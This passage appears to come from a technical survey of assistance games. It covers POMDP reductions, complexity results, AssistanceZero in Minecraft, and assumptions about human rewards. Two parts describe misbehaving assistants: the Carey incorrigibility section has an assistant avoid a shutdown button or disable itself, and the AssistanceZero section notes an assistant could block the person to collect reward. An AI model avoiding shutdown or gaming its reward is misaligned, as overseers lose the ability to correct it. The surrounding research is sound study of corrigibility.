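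In this early test, the "person" was an algorithm that knew exactly how the robot would interpret each path, and the researchers had tuned η beforehand. The results support the claim that an expert demonstration can be a poor lesson, but they do not show whether people teach as the algorithm did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users would, and advised designers to expect it.

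### Agreeing on what an action means

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their reduction assumes designers can program both players to follow an agreed policy. They say this may not be feasible, though the solution could still help train people to be better teachers. A designer can program the assistant to follow its part of the policy, but the person has to discover her part or be told it.

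The kettle example shows why this is difficult. Two of the four rules have an average return of 8.5, but they give the kettle opposite meanings. If the person fills it for coffee while the assistant takes a filled kettle to mean tea, a coffee-lover gets 1 and a tea-lover gets 0. The average of 0.5 is far below the 6 they would get if the person didn't try to communicate. Hadfield-Menell found a similar danger in a different game, where a person uses actions to tell the assistant which of several options to try. The best codes in that game allow optimal learning, but the results can be arbitrarily bad if the two players use different codes.

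*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) describes equilibria in which the person chooses actions partly to inform the robot (she is pedagogic) and the robot interprets her actions with that in mind (it is pragmatic). It notes that there may be more than one such equilibrium, each with its own actions and interpretations. Sometimes the prior favours one of them. If 60% of people want coffee, the code in which filling the kettle means coffee has an average return of 9.0, compared with 8.8 for the opposite code, because the more common type keeps the benefit of the kettle. But the person will find that code only if she knows the prior and makes the same calculation as the designer.

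Malik and colleagues examined what happens when the person does not teach. In a cooking task with four recipes and three ingredients, they paired robots trained on different human models with several kinds of simulated person. When the person acted to teach, the pair made the right meal more than 90% of the time, even if she sometimes made mistakes. When she acted as though she were alone, the success rate fell to about 70%, or about 40% if she also made mistakes. They also ran a small pilot study with real people and found some signs of teaching, but they call this evidence very preliminary.

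### One round of reasoning about each other

In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proposed a way for the two players to arrive at the same code without agreeing on it beforehand. Both players start from how a person would act alone and reason from there. The paper's example is a person and a robot who take turns building a shape out of four blocks. The first two blocks form a short stack. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks beside the stack, while the tall shape needs one beside it and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns 1 and each misplaced block loses 1.

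The reasoning has four steps.

1. A literal person acts as though she were alone. If she wants the wide shape, she places a block at the side. If she wants the tall one, she is equally likely to place it at the side or on top.
2. A literal assistant expects this behaviour and updates its belief accordingly. Its response is somewhat noisy, so it sometimes makes the worse move.
3. A teaching person predicts the literal assistant's responses and chooses the action that leads to the best result for her.
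4. A pragmatic assistant interprets her action as coming from a teaching person. This is the assistant that the designer actually builds.

If the literal assistant initially gives the wide shape a probability b below one third, a person who wants that shape has no way to get it. After the assistant sees a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape is b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b), which is still below one half, however rational the assistant takes the person to be. With b = 0.2, the belief rises only to one third, so the assistant puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts by placing a block on top, the assistant puts the last one at the side, and they again build the tall shape.

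When the person teaches, her choice removes the ambiguity. After she places a block on top, the literal assistant is convinced that she wants the tall shape. After she places one at the side, it is less certain. With b = 0.2 and the noise level that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use in their plots, the literal assistant makes the wrong move for the tall shape about 12% of the time after a block on top and about 34% of the time after a block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape therefore expects 1.76 from placing a block on top and 1.32 from placing one at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape expects 0.68 from the side and −0.24 from the top. Each type now has a different best action, so if the person chooses reliably, the pragmatic assistant can identify the shape from one move.

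Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the resulting code to a Schelling focal point, a solution that people settle on without discussion because it stands out, such as meeting at noon. Here, the behaviour of a person acting alone makes one code stand out. Their theorem covers games in which every θ has its own signal and no signal reduces the person's reward. In these games, one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies, because the players do as well as they would if the assistant had known θ from the start. Checking whether a game qualifies takes a number of steps proportional to |Θ| · |Aᴴ| · |Aᴿ|. This product is 250 in the case where the coordinator has 49 million choices.

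Critics of pragmatic assistants object that they depend on the person intending to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such an assistant responds more to what the person does, which gives her more control whether or not its model of her is accurate. They call it corrigible in the sense that she can steer it to any goal, whatever it initially believed. We can compare the two positions using their block game. If 20% of people want the wide shape and the assistant knows this, the average rewards are as follows.

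| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Teaching person | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic assistant does better than the literal one with people who teach, but worse with people who don't. A literal person who wants the tall shape starts at the side half the time, and the pragmatic assistant then builds the wrong shape. Once she learns the code, she can get either shape from the pragmatic assistant, whereas she can never get the wide shape from the literal one. The reply is therefore right that the pragmatic assistant gives her more control, but she may get worse results until she learns how to use it.

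The theorem also applies only to a restricted set of games. The kettle example does not qualify, because one type of person must give up the benefit of filling the kettle to be understood. Reasoning from the literal person does not help there either, since she fills the kettle whatever she wants, so her action is evidence for neither code. Every θ needs its own action, so a game with more possible rewards than human actions cannot qualify. The Minecraft task of Laidlaw and colleagues has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so no single move could identify the plan. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work the case where one action fits several goals and the person has to teach over many steps.

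## What does the reduction make computable?

Writing an assistance game as a POMDP puts the problem in a lower complexity class than a general Dec-POMDP, lets designers use existing POMDP algorithms, and reduces what the assistant must remember to the current state and a belief about θ. The resulting POMDP can still be far too large to solve exactly.

### Complexity classes

A complexity class groups problems by how much time or memory their hardest cases require as the problem description gets longer. For planning, the usual question is whether any policy reaches a given expected reward within a given number of steps, which is at most roughly proportional to the length of the description. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

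| Problem | Class | Running time in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Dec-POMDP with two or more agents | NEXP-complete | Provably more than polynomial; known methods take doubly exponential time |
| POMDP | PSPACE-complete | Known methods take exponential time but only polynomial memory |
| POMDP in a deterministic world | NP-complete | Known methods take exponential time, but a proposed solution is quick to check |
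| Hidden-goal MDP, even in a deterministic world | PSPACE-complete | As for a POMDP |
| Helper-action MDP | PSPACE-complete | As for a POMDP |
| Helper-action MDP with a deterministic user | Polynomial | Efficient algorithms exist |

Bernstein and colleagues proved the result for Dec-POMDPs. PSPACE-complete problems are easier than Dec-POMDPs but still hard. Most researchers expect that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for them, since one would also give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP, but nobody has proved this.

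The gap between the two classes comes from how a planner can search. Suppose an agent has two actions and two possible observations at each step. Over ten steps, there are about a million sequences of actions and observations, and a planner for a single agent can work through them, choosing the best action after each history separately. When two agents see different things, the planner has to compare whole policies instead, because an agent's action has to suit every history that its partner might have had. Each agent has 1,023 possible observation histories at which it must act, and therefore 2¹⁰²³ policies.

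An assistance game avoids this problem because each of the coordinator's rules for the person is a list of |Θ| human actions. A planner can try the rules one at a time without running out of memory, though it may run out of time.

Fixing the person's behaviour in advance does not make the worst case easier. Fern and colleagues prove this by turning a logical formula into an assistance problem in which each possible goal is one clause of the formula. The person and the assistant take turns making variables true or false, the person at random, and the reward is 1 if the person's goal clause ends up true. The assistant can expect a reward of 1 only if it can make every clause true whatever the person does, and deciding whether it can is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The world in this construction is deterministic, but the person's random choices create the uncertainty.

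Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological, because the person's actions give almost no information about the goal until it is too late to use it. Real behaviour usually gives useful evidence much sooner.

### Helping one action at a time

Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, looked for a restricted problem in which simple methods work well. In their helper-action MDP, the assistant offers help with one action before each of the person's moves. If the action suits her goal, she accepts and both receive a reward of 1. If not, she carries on as she would have alone and loses nothing. A computer that suggests folders for saving a file fits this description, since a bad suggestion does the user no harm. In the drinks example, moving the right jar within reach would count as a helper action, but making the drink would not, because making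 the wrong one would waste the hot water.

Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete, but a short-sighted policy comes close. It tracks the goals that the person's behaviour has not ruled out and offers the help that suits the largest share of them, weighted by prior probability. Each refusal at least halves the total prior probability of the remaining goals. If the offer suited at least half of them by weight, the refusal rules those out. Otherwise, the action she took instead also suited less than half, since no action suited more than the offer did, and only the goals suited by her action remain.

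The expected number of refusals is therefore at most the entropy of the prior, which measures how uncertain the goal is at the start. With 1,024 equally likely folders, the user refuses at most ten suggestions on average, however long the episode lasts. A designer who doesn't know which folders are popular can treat them all as equally likely, and the limit of ten still holds. Fern and Tadepalli also construct a case with the same number of goals in which every policy leads to at least five refusals on average, so no general limit could be lower than five. The guarantee requires a user who is competent without help and always accepts useful help.

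### Beliefs and approximate solvers

A person with five actions can produce about 95 trillion different sequences of 20 actions. With ten values of θ, the belief summarises any of these sequences in ten probabilities, and it stays the same size as the interaction gets longer. However, the number of possible beliefs grows quickly with the number of values of θ. If every probability is a multiple of one tenth, there are 11 possible beliefs over two values, 92,378 over ten and about 20 million over twenty.

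Approximate solvers avoid considering all of them. Point-based value iteration (PBVI) plans for a selected set of beliefs and applies the results to others nearby. Malik and colleagues prove that their version of PBVI has an error of at most

(R_max − R_min) · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest distance from any belief the assistant could reach to the nearest selected one. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 4, while the highest possible return is 20. A guarantee of high accuracy therefore needs a very dense set of beliefs, although the method may do much better in practice.

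Partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP) samples possible futures instead of selecting beliefs in advance. It repeatedly draws a hidden state from the current belief, simulates what would follow, and averages the results. It works well with many states but poorly with many actions, because every action adds a branch to its search tree.

An approximation called QMDP takes less computation because it assumes that the agent will know the hidden state after the current step. This assumption can make an assistant useless. In the drinks example with even odds, suppose the person is sitting still and the assistant can wait without penalty. The expected return is 7 for asking and 5 for making coffee. QMDP gives waiting a value of 8, because it assumes that the assistant will know the right drink after waiting. The assistant waits, learns nothing and repeats the same calculation. Lazarski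 and Fernández Fisac extend QMDP to two players and show that it is exact in their special class of games, where one human action reveals θ.

### Choosing the person's action separately for each θ

Designers could in principle use any of these solvers on the coordinator POMDP, but its action space grows exponentially with the number of values of θ. In 2018, Malik and colleagues removed this obstacle with an algorithm that starts with a plan for the assistant, rather than first choosing a rule for the person and then working out the assistant's response. The plan σ specifies an action aᴿ now and a further plan v(aᴴ) for each action aᴴ the person might take.

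Once the plan is fixed, a person who knows θ can work out what will follow from each of her actions. Her best choice does not depend on what she would have done with a different θ, because the plan already determines how the assistant will respond. The players share a reward, so choosing the best action for each θ also gives the best average. The value of plan σ in state (s, θ) is

α_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ · max_{aᴴ} Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · α_{v(aᴴ)}(s′, θ).

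This is the usual Bellman update with an extra maximum over the person's actions. In the version of the drinks example where the person can fill the kettle or stand still, the assistant has four possible plans.

| Assistant's plan | Coffee-lover's best choice | Tea-lover's best choice | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee if she fills the kettle, otherwise tea | Fill (11) | Stand still (6) | 8.5 |
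| Tea if she fills the kettle, otherwise coffee | Stand still (10) | Fill (7) | 8.5 |
| Always coffee | Fill (11) | Fill (1) | 6 |
| Always tea | Fill (1) | Fill (7) | 4 |

These calculations find both useful codes without listing any rules for the person. With ten values of θ and five human actions, the algorithm makes 50 evaluations for each plan, whereas the coordinator would have to consider almost ten million rules. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal and that the time and memory needed for each step of value iteration fall by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|.

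The change also allows for people who make mistakes. The designer replaces the maximum with an average over the person's actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. The probabilities can follow a Boltzmann model or any other rule based on her Q-values, the expected returns from her possible actions. These returns depend on the assistant's future responses, so the model describes someone who may choose badly but understands how the assistant will react. It leaves out a person who acts from habit or misunderstands the assistant. The proof of optimality uses the maximum, so it applies to a person who always chooses the best action.

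Malik and colleagues tested the method on their cooking task. With two ingredients and two recipes, ordinary value iteration took 4.4 seconds and the new version took 0.07. With three recipes, the times were 395 seconds and 0.11 seconds, so the new version was more than 3,500 times faster. With four or more recipes, the ordinary method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a problem with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. Extra ingredients made the problem harder for both methods because they add actions. With three ingredients, the new method took five seconds and the ordinary one had not finished after two hours.

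They also adapted POMCP. In a task with four ingredients and four recipes, the adapted version averaged a value of 0.63 after 30,000 samples, compared with 0.43 for the original. One of the problems they solved had about 10¹⁰ states. These were large assistance games for 2018, but they had only a handful of possible rewards. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac wrote in 2026 that, even with this exponential saving, planning over beliefs was still too slow to do while an assistant is running.

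### AssistanceZero

In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues studied a Minecraft task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier experiments. The task takes place on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which is empty or holds one of nine types of block. There are more than 20,000 actions, although most are unavailable at any given moment. The shared reward is 1 for an action that brings the structure closer to the person's plan and −1 for one that takes it further away. An episode can last 1,500 steps.

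The first attempt used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it produces. The standard version learned to build almost nothing. An assistant that doesn't yet understand the person's goal usually places the wrong block, so early in training PPO mainly learns to avoid placing blocks. The rewards are also noisy because many result from the person's actions.

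The AssistanceZero algorithm separates prediction from planning. It extends AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with tree search to play games such as chess and Go. AlphaZero can simulate a move because it is given the rules, but an assistant has to predict what the person will do and how much reward will follow. AssistanceZero therefore uses a network that takes the history so far and outputs a suggested action, an estimate of the future return, a prediction of the hidden reward parameters θ, and a prediction of the person's next action.

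Each simulation in the tree search has four steps.

1. Choose an assistant action that looks valuable or that earlier simulations have rarely tried.
2. Sample a human action from the network's prediction.
3. Compute the next state and estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted values of θ.
4. Repeat until the search reaches a new history, then use the network's estimate of the future return and update the values of the actions that led there.

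During training, the algorithm runs 100 simulations before each action. It then trains the network to suggest the actions that the search favored and to predict the returns, the human actions and the true θ, which is available because training takes place in simulation. The best possible prediction of θ is the posterior given by Bayes' rule, so the network learns from examples to approximate a belief that it could never calculate exactly.

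The following results come from 1,000 episodes with a simulated person and houses that were not in the training data.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best version of PPO received reward only for its own actions, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that training with this reward no longer solves the assistance game. Such an assistant could gain reward by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

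AssistanceZero still built 27.3% of the house when the tree search was removed after training, so the network had already learned what the search could contribute. Memory was far more important. In a separate test, a version whose network could not carry information from one step to the next, and so could not accumulate evidence about θ, contributed nothing, while the full version built about 25% of the house.

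### Modelling the builder

These results depend on the simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several human models using recordings of five people building houses in 18 episodes. A lower prediction error in the table means the model gave higher probability to what people did.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for reward with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
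| Trained for reward with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of recorded actions | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with tree search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The human models trained for reward built too quickly and predicted people's actions poorly, and assistants trained with them did worst when paired with other human models. Imitation alone predicted individual actions well, but small errors accumulated and the model fell behind. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model that combined imitation with search. With this model, the simulated person needed 245 actions alone and 179 with AssistanceZero. An assistant that imitated a human helper reduced the number only to 241. The comparison somewhat favours AssistanceZero, because the imitating assistant had just nine recorded episodes of a human helper to learn from.

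In a study with 16 participants, each person built the same house four times: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. The order varied, and everyone did a practice round first. Participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. The study was small, but it tested the assistant on people whose behaviour the designers had not programmed.

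### What remains of the exact reduction

AssistanceZero still treats the task as an assistance POMDP, but it approximates the belief, the human model and the planning, and its policy is not guaranteed to be optimal.

The approximation of the belief is the most drastic. The network gives a separate probability distribution over block types for each of the 1,100 locations, so the belief consists of 11,000 numbers and leaves out correlations between locations. If the walls are either all wood or all stone, the network can give even odds of wood and stone at every location, but it cannot represent that the blocks will match.

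The reward counts blocks one at a time, so the expected reward for placing a block depends only on the probabilities at that location. The network also takes the longer history as input, so after the person places a wooden block, it can raise the probability of wood everywhere. A reward that depended on several blocks matching would need a richer belief than separate probabilities for each location.

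AssistanceZero largely leaves out teaching by the human. It learns a best response to a fixed human model, and the chosen model plans as though the assistant will do nothing. The simulated person therefore never selects a block in order to inform the assistant.

### Results from 2026

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested applying the same approach to chatbots, with a written task as θ, one language model playing the user and another judging whether the assistant completed the task. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a similar setup that takes users' goals from real conversations, trains assistants with simulated users and gives the judge information that the assistant lacks. It warns that an assistant trained this way may overfit to the simulator and do badly with real people.

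Another way to handle a very large Θ is to consider only a few possible goals at a time. *MindZero* (2026) tests this in a small grid world where a person wants to join two blocks of particular colours. At every step, the model has to generate plausible goals from scratch while it helps. Waiting for certainty leaves less time to help, but committing early to the wrong goal can greatly hinder the person.

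*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a game in which the person acts once and the assistant responds once is hard to solve exactly. A pair of policies assigns a human action to each θ and an assistant action to each human action, so there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ|^|Aᴴ| pairs. With ten values of θ and five actions for each player, that is about 30 billion. Choosing the person's action separately for each θ, as Malik and colleagues do, leaves 3,125 plans for the assistant, but this number still grows exponentially with the number of human actions.

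For repeated games, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms whose reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that of the best fixed pair of policies, even if θ varies between rounds. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless efficient randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP, which most researchers doubt. The limit applies even when a single planner chooses both policies. If the human policy is fixed, the one-step game is easy to solve when Θ is small enough to list, because the assistant can update its belief after each possible human action and choose the best response.

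### How the costs grow

An exact belief update evaluates the human model once for every value of θ, which is impossible with 10⁴⁰⁰ values. The complexity classes don't show that the update is feasible, because they measure difficulty relative to the length of a description that lists every θ. The size of AssistanceZero's belief grows only with the number of locations and block types. Doubling the number of locations doubles the length of the belief but roughly squares the number of possible houses.

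The number of possible plans grows rapidly with the horizon. With two actions for each player, the assistant has 2 plans for one step, 8 for two steps, 128 for three and 32,768 for four. Exact solvers discard plans that are never best, but the number soon grows too large for them anyway. AssistanceZero samples possible futures instead, which takes a large but predictable amount of computation. Its training settings amount to about 8.2 million steps with 100 simulations each, or roughly 820 million simulations.

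A richer human model also requires more computation. If the person has a private mood with two possible values, an exact belief must cover twice as many combinations. In AssistanceZero, the simulated person acts at each of the 8.2 million training steps, and the chosen human model runs its own tree search every time. If the model also had to include how the person responds to the assistant's policy, the designers would have to revise the model as the assistant learned.

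## What does the reduction assume about the human's reward?

The assistance POMDP relies on six assumptions about the person's reward: that a true θ exists and stays fixed, that Θ contains it, that she knows it, that the human model is right, that rewards under different θ share one scale, and that a single number can express how good each outcome is for her. When one of these fails, the obvious fix is to add the missing quantity to the hidden state. This works if it has a definite value and the assistant can observe something that depends on it. Otherwise the assistant's belief about it stays at the prior, so the designer's guess determines what the assistant does.

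### A true reward that stays fixed

Because θ never changes in the model, the belief update gives old evidence the same weight as new evidence. In the drinks example, each reach for the coffee jar multiplies the odds that the person wants coffee by about 3.8, and each reach for the tea tin divides them by about 6.4. If she reaches for the jar ten times and then switches to tea, she has to reach for the tin eight times before the assistant considers tea more likely.

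A fixed θ can describe some preferences that appear to change, because θ can stand for a whole rule, such as "coffee before noon and tea afterwards", provided the world state includes the time. If the rule itself changes, the model must include transitions that change θ.

A person who has no θ to find is harder to deal with. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, draw on cognitive science research, according to which people construct many preferences when asked about them. A guest may have no preference between coffee and tea until her host offers both, and may then accept whichever the host mentioned last. An assistant that treats her answer as evidence will still compute a belief about θ, because Bayes' rule distributes probability over the members of Θ whether or not any of them describes her.

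Ma and colleagues propose the open-universe assistance game, which replaces θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during the interaction. In their example, a person asks a shopping assistant for cake ingredients, then decides on a vanilla cake for twelve, then adds that it must be dairy-free. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant has satisfied. The game can describe someone who works out what she wants as she goes along, and the designer doesn't have to list the person's possible goals in advance.

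The added realism makes exact planning infeasible. Ma and colleagues call exact inference in these games intractable, so their system uses a language model to generate possible goals from the conversation, remove unlikely ones and rank the rest. They report that it outperforms systems without explicit goal tracking in shopping, household and coding tasks, mostly with simulated users, but they don't claim that it is optimal or that it converges.

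### A set that contains the truth

The belief update multiplies each prior probability by a likelihood, so a θ with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the person does. If the true θ is missing, more evidence can make the assistant confident in a false one. Suppose a person wants cocoa, which is not in Θ, and moves the coffee jar and the tea tin equally often while looking for it. Each pair of movements multiplies the odds on coffee by 3.8/6.4, or about 0.59. After ten pairs, the assistant is 99.5% sure that she wants tea. This happens because a tea-lover in its model reaches for the wrong container more often than a coffee-lover does, and so fits her behaviour slightly better.

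A missing θ also affects whether the assistant accepts correction. Suppose coffee is worth 10 to a coffee-lover but −6 to a tea-lover, because it keeps her awake. If the person is equally likely to be either, making coffee is worth 2 on average and doing nothing is worth 0. Offering coffee and letting her refuse is worth 5, since she will refuse only if she is a tea-lover. An assistant whose Θ contains only coffee-lovers expects 10 from making coffee at once. It has no reason to let her decide, because it expects no more than 10 from offering, and less if it thinks she might refuse by mistake.

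*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an error in the reward function R can do the same damage even when Θ is correct. In its example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, so the risky action is slightly better when θ is 0 and disastrous when θ is 1. The human knows θ and recommends an action. But in 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the assistant calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54, both better than 1, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice.

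In 5% of cases θ = 1, and the faulty assistant loses 50 each time, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Even a human who always recommends the right action averages about −1.05. A shutdown button doesn't help if the assistant decides whether to obey, because the faulty version still expects more from continuing than from shutting down.

Earlier theorems had shown that an assistant never does harm in expectation when it departs from a human's recommendation. Carey points out that these theorems require the assistant to have the correct posterior over θ. With the sign error, the assistant's posterior is wrong and does not converge to the truth.

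Suppose the designers instead program the assistant to obey every shutdown order. The human can then recommend the safe action and shut the assistant down if it does something else. This gives 1 when the assistant works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if there is a route on which the human cannot press the button, the faulty assistant takes it. Rewarding shutdown generously makes even a working assistant switch itself off. If the designers compensate the assistant for exactly what it loses by shutting down, it will avoid the button for even a trivial gain.

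The assistant could also test its model before relying on it. In a proposal by Milli and colleagues, which Carey discusses, the assistant follows the human's recommendations for a fixed period and checks whether its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it defers to her from then on. Carey's counterexample is an assistant whose software records two different actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. The human always takes what the software records as that action, so the assistant predicts perfectly during the test and afterwards always performs the bad action.

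Enlarging Θ makes such failures less likely, and open-universe games remove the need for a complete list. Neither would correct Carey's sign error, which lies in how the assistant converts θ into reward. Carey concludes that designers need a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the prior and the reward function are wrong. He thinks describing such a system within the assistance-game framework is feasible, but his own attempts to remove the incentive to avoid the button failed.

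### A person who knows what she wants

The human model π_H(aᴴ | s, θ) makes the person's action depend on θ, which assumes she knows it. But she may still be learning what she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this case using a multi-armed bandit, a problem of repeated choice among options, or "arms", whose average rewards are unknown at the start. In each round, the person suggests an arm, the robot decides which arm to pull, and only the person sees the reward. θ is fixed and determines how rewarding each arm is, but neither player knows it.

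Suppose a person knows that coffee is worth 6 to her but has never had tea. A cup of tea would be worth 10 to her four times out of five and 0 otherwise, for an average of 8. She tries it once and then always chooses the drink with the better average so far. If the first cup is bad, she goes back to coffee and never learns that she would usually enjoy tea more. An assistant that assumes she knows her own taste takes her steady choice as strong evidence that coffee is worth more to her. It should instead make her a few more cups of tea so that she can learn how often she likes it.

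Chan and colleagues prove a general version of this. A robot that always pulls the arm the person has suggested most often does well if she suggests the best arm more often than any other. If she is a greedy learner, like the coffee drinker, she and the robot can settle permanently on the worse arm in some problems. Each of her mistakes affects what she learns next, so the mistakes do not average out.

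The reduction can be repaired by adding the person's experience to the hidden state, which becomes (s, m, θ), where m is her private record of past rewards. The assistant then needs beliefs about both θ and what she believes. Chan and colleagues found that the resulting assistants tend to first try arms on the person's behalf, then watch what she suggests, and finally use what they have learned. An assistant that assumes she already knows θ skips the first stage.

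They also found that people who learn well alone are not always the easiest to assist. For example, someone might repeat her last drink if it was good and switch if it was bad. If tea is good 80% of the time and coffee 60%, she will have coffee on a third of days however long she continues. But each drink she suggests reveals whether the last one was good, so an assistant that knows her rule has all the information she has. Chan and colleagues prove that, when rewards are simply good or bad, the pair can do as well as the best possible learner who sees the rewards directly.

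A larger hidden state works well here because the person's suggestions depend on θ and her experience, which both have definite values. But the assistant needs to know how she learns. If it wrongly assumed she switches after a good cup, it would interpret every suggestion backwards.

### A correct model of how she chooses

Designers usually assume noisy rationality, the Boltzmann model used in the drinks example. The factor of 0.2 in that example is a value of the parameter β, which measures how reliably the person chooses. She chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always takes the best action when β is large. In this model, worse mistakes are rarer, which is often realistic. The model does not describe systematic errors, such as reaching for the nearest container.

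Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an assistant could learn a person's biases and her reward together by watching her. They describe her with a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour. If she always reaches for the coffee jar, at least three explanations fit.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
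|---|---|
| Coffee | She takes the drink she prefers |
| Tea | She takes the drink she likes less |
| Neither in particular | She takes coffee from habit |

All three predict the same action every time, so further observations do not change their relative probabilities. The general theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. This holds even if the assistant knows what the person would do in every state.

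This problem is worse than the ambiguity in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, where a block at the side suits both shapes. In that game, a different arrangement of blocks could distinguish the two goals. But if the person's biases are completely unknown, watching her in more situations may not help.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of the human's behaviour does not distinguish a reward from its opposite. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Given a program for any explanation, a programmer can reverse the reward and make the planner pursue the reverse of whatever reward it receives. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer.

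They also show that some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. Realistic explanations are probably longer because they must specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture, but the result about opposite rewards does not depend on it.

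Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must supply "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible and what counts as a mistake. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, make the biases part of the hidden state. If ψ stands for the person's biases, the belief update becomes

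b′(θ, ψ) ∝ b(θ, ψ) · π_H(aᴴ | s, θ, ψ).

Suppose the person either chooses as in the original drinks example or has a bias that makes her reach for the front container 90% of the time, whatever she wants. The four combinations of drink and bias are equally likely at first, and the coffee jar is in front. After she reaches for it, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.61 to her wanting coffee, compared with 0.79 if it ignored the possible bias. It then swaps the containers, and she reaches for the tea tin, now in front. The probability that she has the bias rises to 0.85, and the probability that she wants coffee falls to 0.48. An assistant that ignored the bias would now assign tea a probability of 0.63.

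The method worked because the designer listed just two ways of choosing. If every coffee-lover on the list were matched by an equally likely tea-lover who behaves identically, the belief in coffee would stay at 0.50 forever. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that an assistant cannot always identify both the biases and the reward. In their simulations of planning a day trip and managing an inventory, assistants that inferred biases still did better than assistants that ignored them.

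An assistant needs a good model of the person even when it knows the reward. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, consider a user who can take a safe path worth 0.5 or a risky one. The risky path leads to a second choice, where the right move is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. Alone, she takes the safe path, and if she reached the second choice she would guess. An assistant recommends the best moves, and she accepts each recommendation with probability α. Her expected reward is

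(1 − α)/2 + α².

If she accepts 30% of the time, this is 0.44, so the advice makes her worse off and recommending the safe path would be better. In a small simulated world, Dieckow and Murena found that assistants did worst when they greatly overestimated how often the user would accept their suggestions.

### One scale for every possible reward

An uncertain assistant maximises the mean reward R̄, which makes sense only if a reward of 1 means the same thing under every θ. Suppose the designer of the drinks example multiplies all the tea-lover's rewards by ten, so that she gets a reward of 60 for tea instead of 6, and −10 for an interruption instead of −1. With even odds and reliable answers, the expected returns change as follows.

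| Plan | Original rewards | Tea-lover's rewards × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Make coffee at once | 5 | 5 |
| Make tea at once | 3 | 30 |
| Ask first | 7 | 29.5 |

The assistant now makes tea instead of coffee when it cannot ask, and it no longer asks when it can. Yet a tea-lover who chooses according to her rewards would still make the same choices between drinks, and between having a drink and being left in peace.

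Armstrong and Mindermann describe this kind of rescaling as unproblematic, because multiplying a reward function by a positive number does not change which behaviour is best. That is true for an assistant that knows θ, but not for one that averages over several values of θ, since the multiplier then determines how much each value counts.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, note that consistent choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences. Noisy choices seem to offer a way to measure the scale as well, because the person picks the better option more reliably as the difference in value grows. With β = 0.2, a person who values tea at 6 reaches for the tin 77% of the time, while one who values it at 60 almost always does.

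But behaviour reveals only the product of β and the reward. A tea-lover with rewards ten times larger and a β of 0.02 also reaches for the tin 77% of the time. To compare her with a coffee-lover, the assistant has to assume that both choose equally reliably, but someone may choose her drinks carelessly and still care about them just as much.

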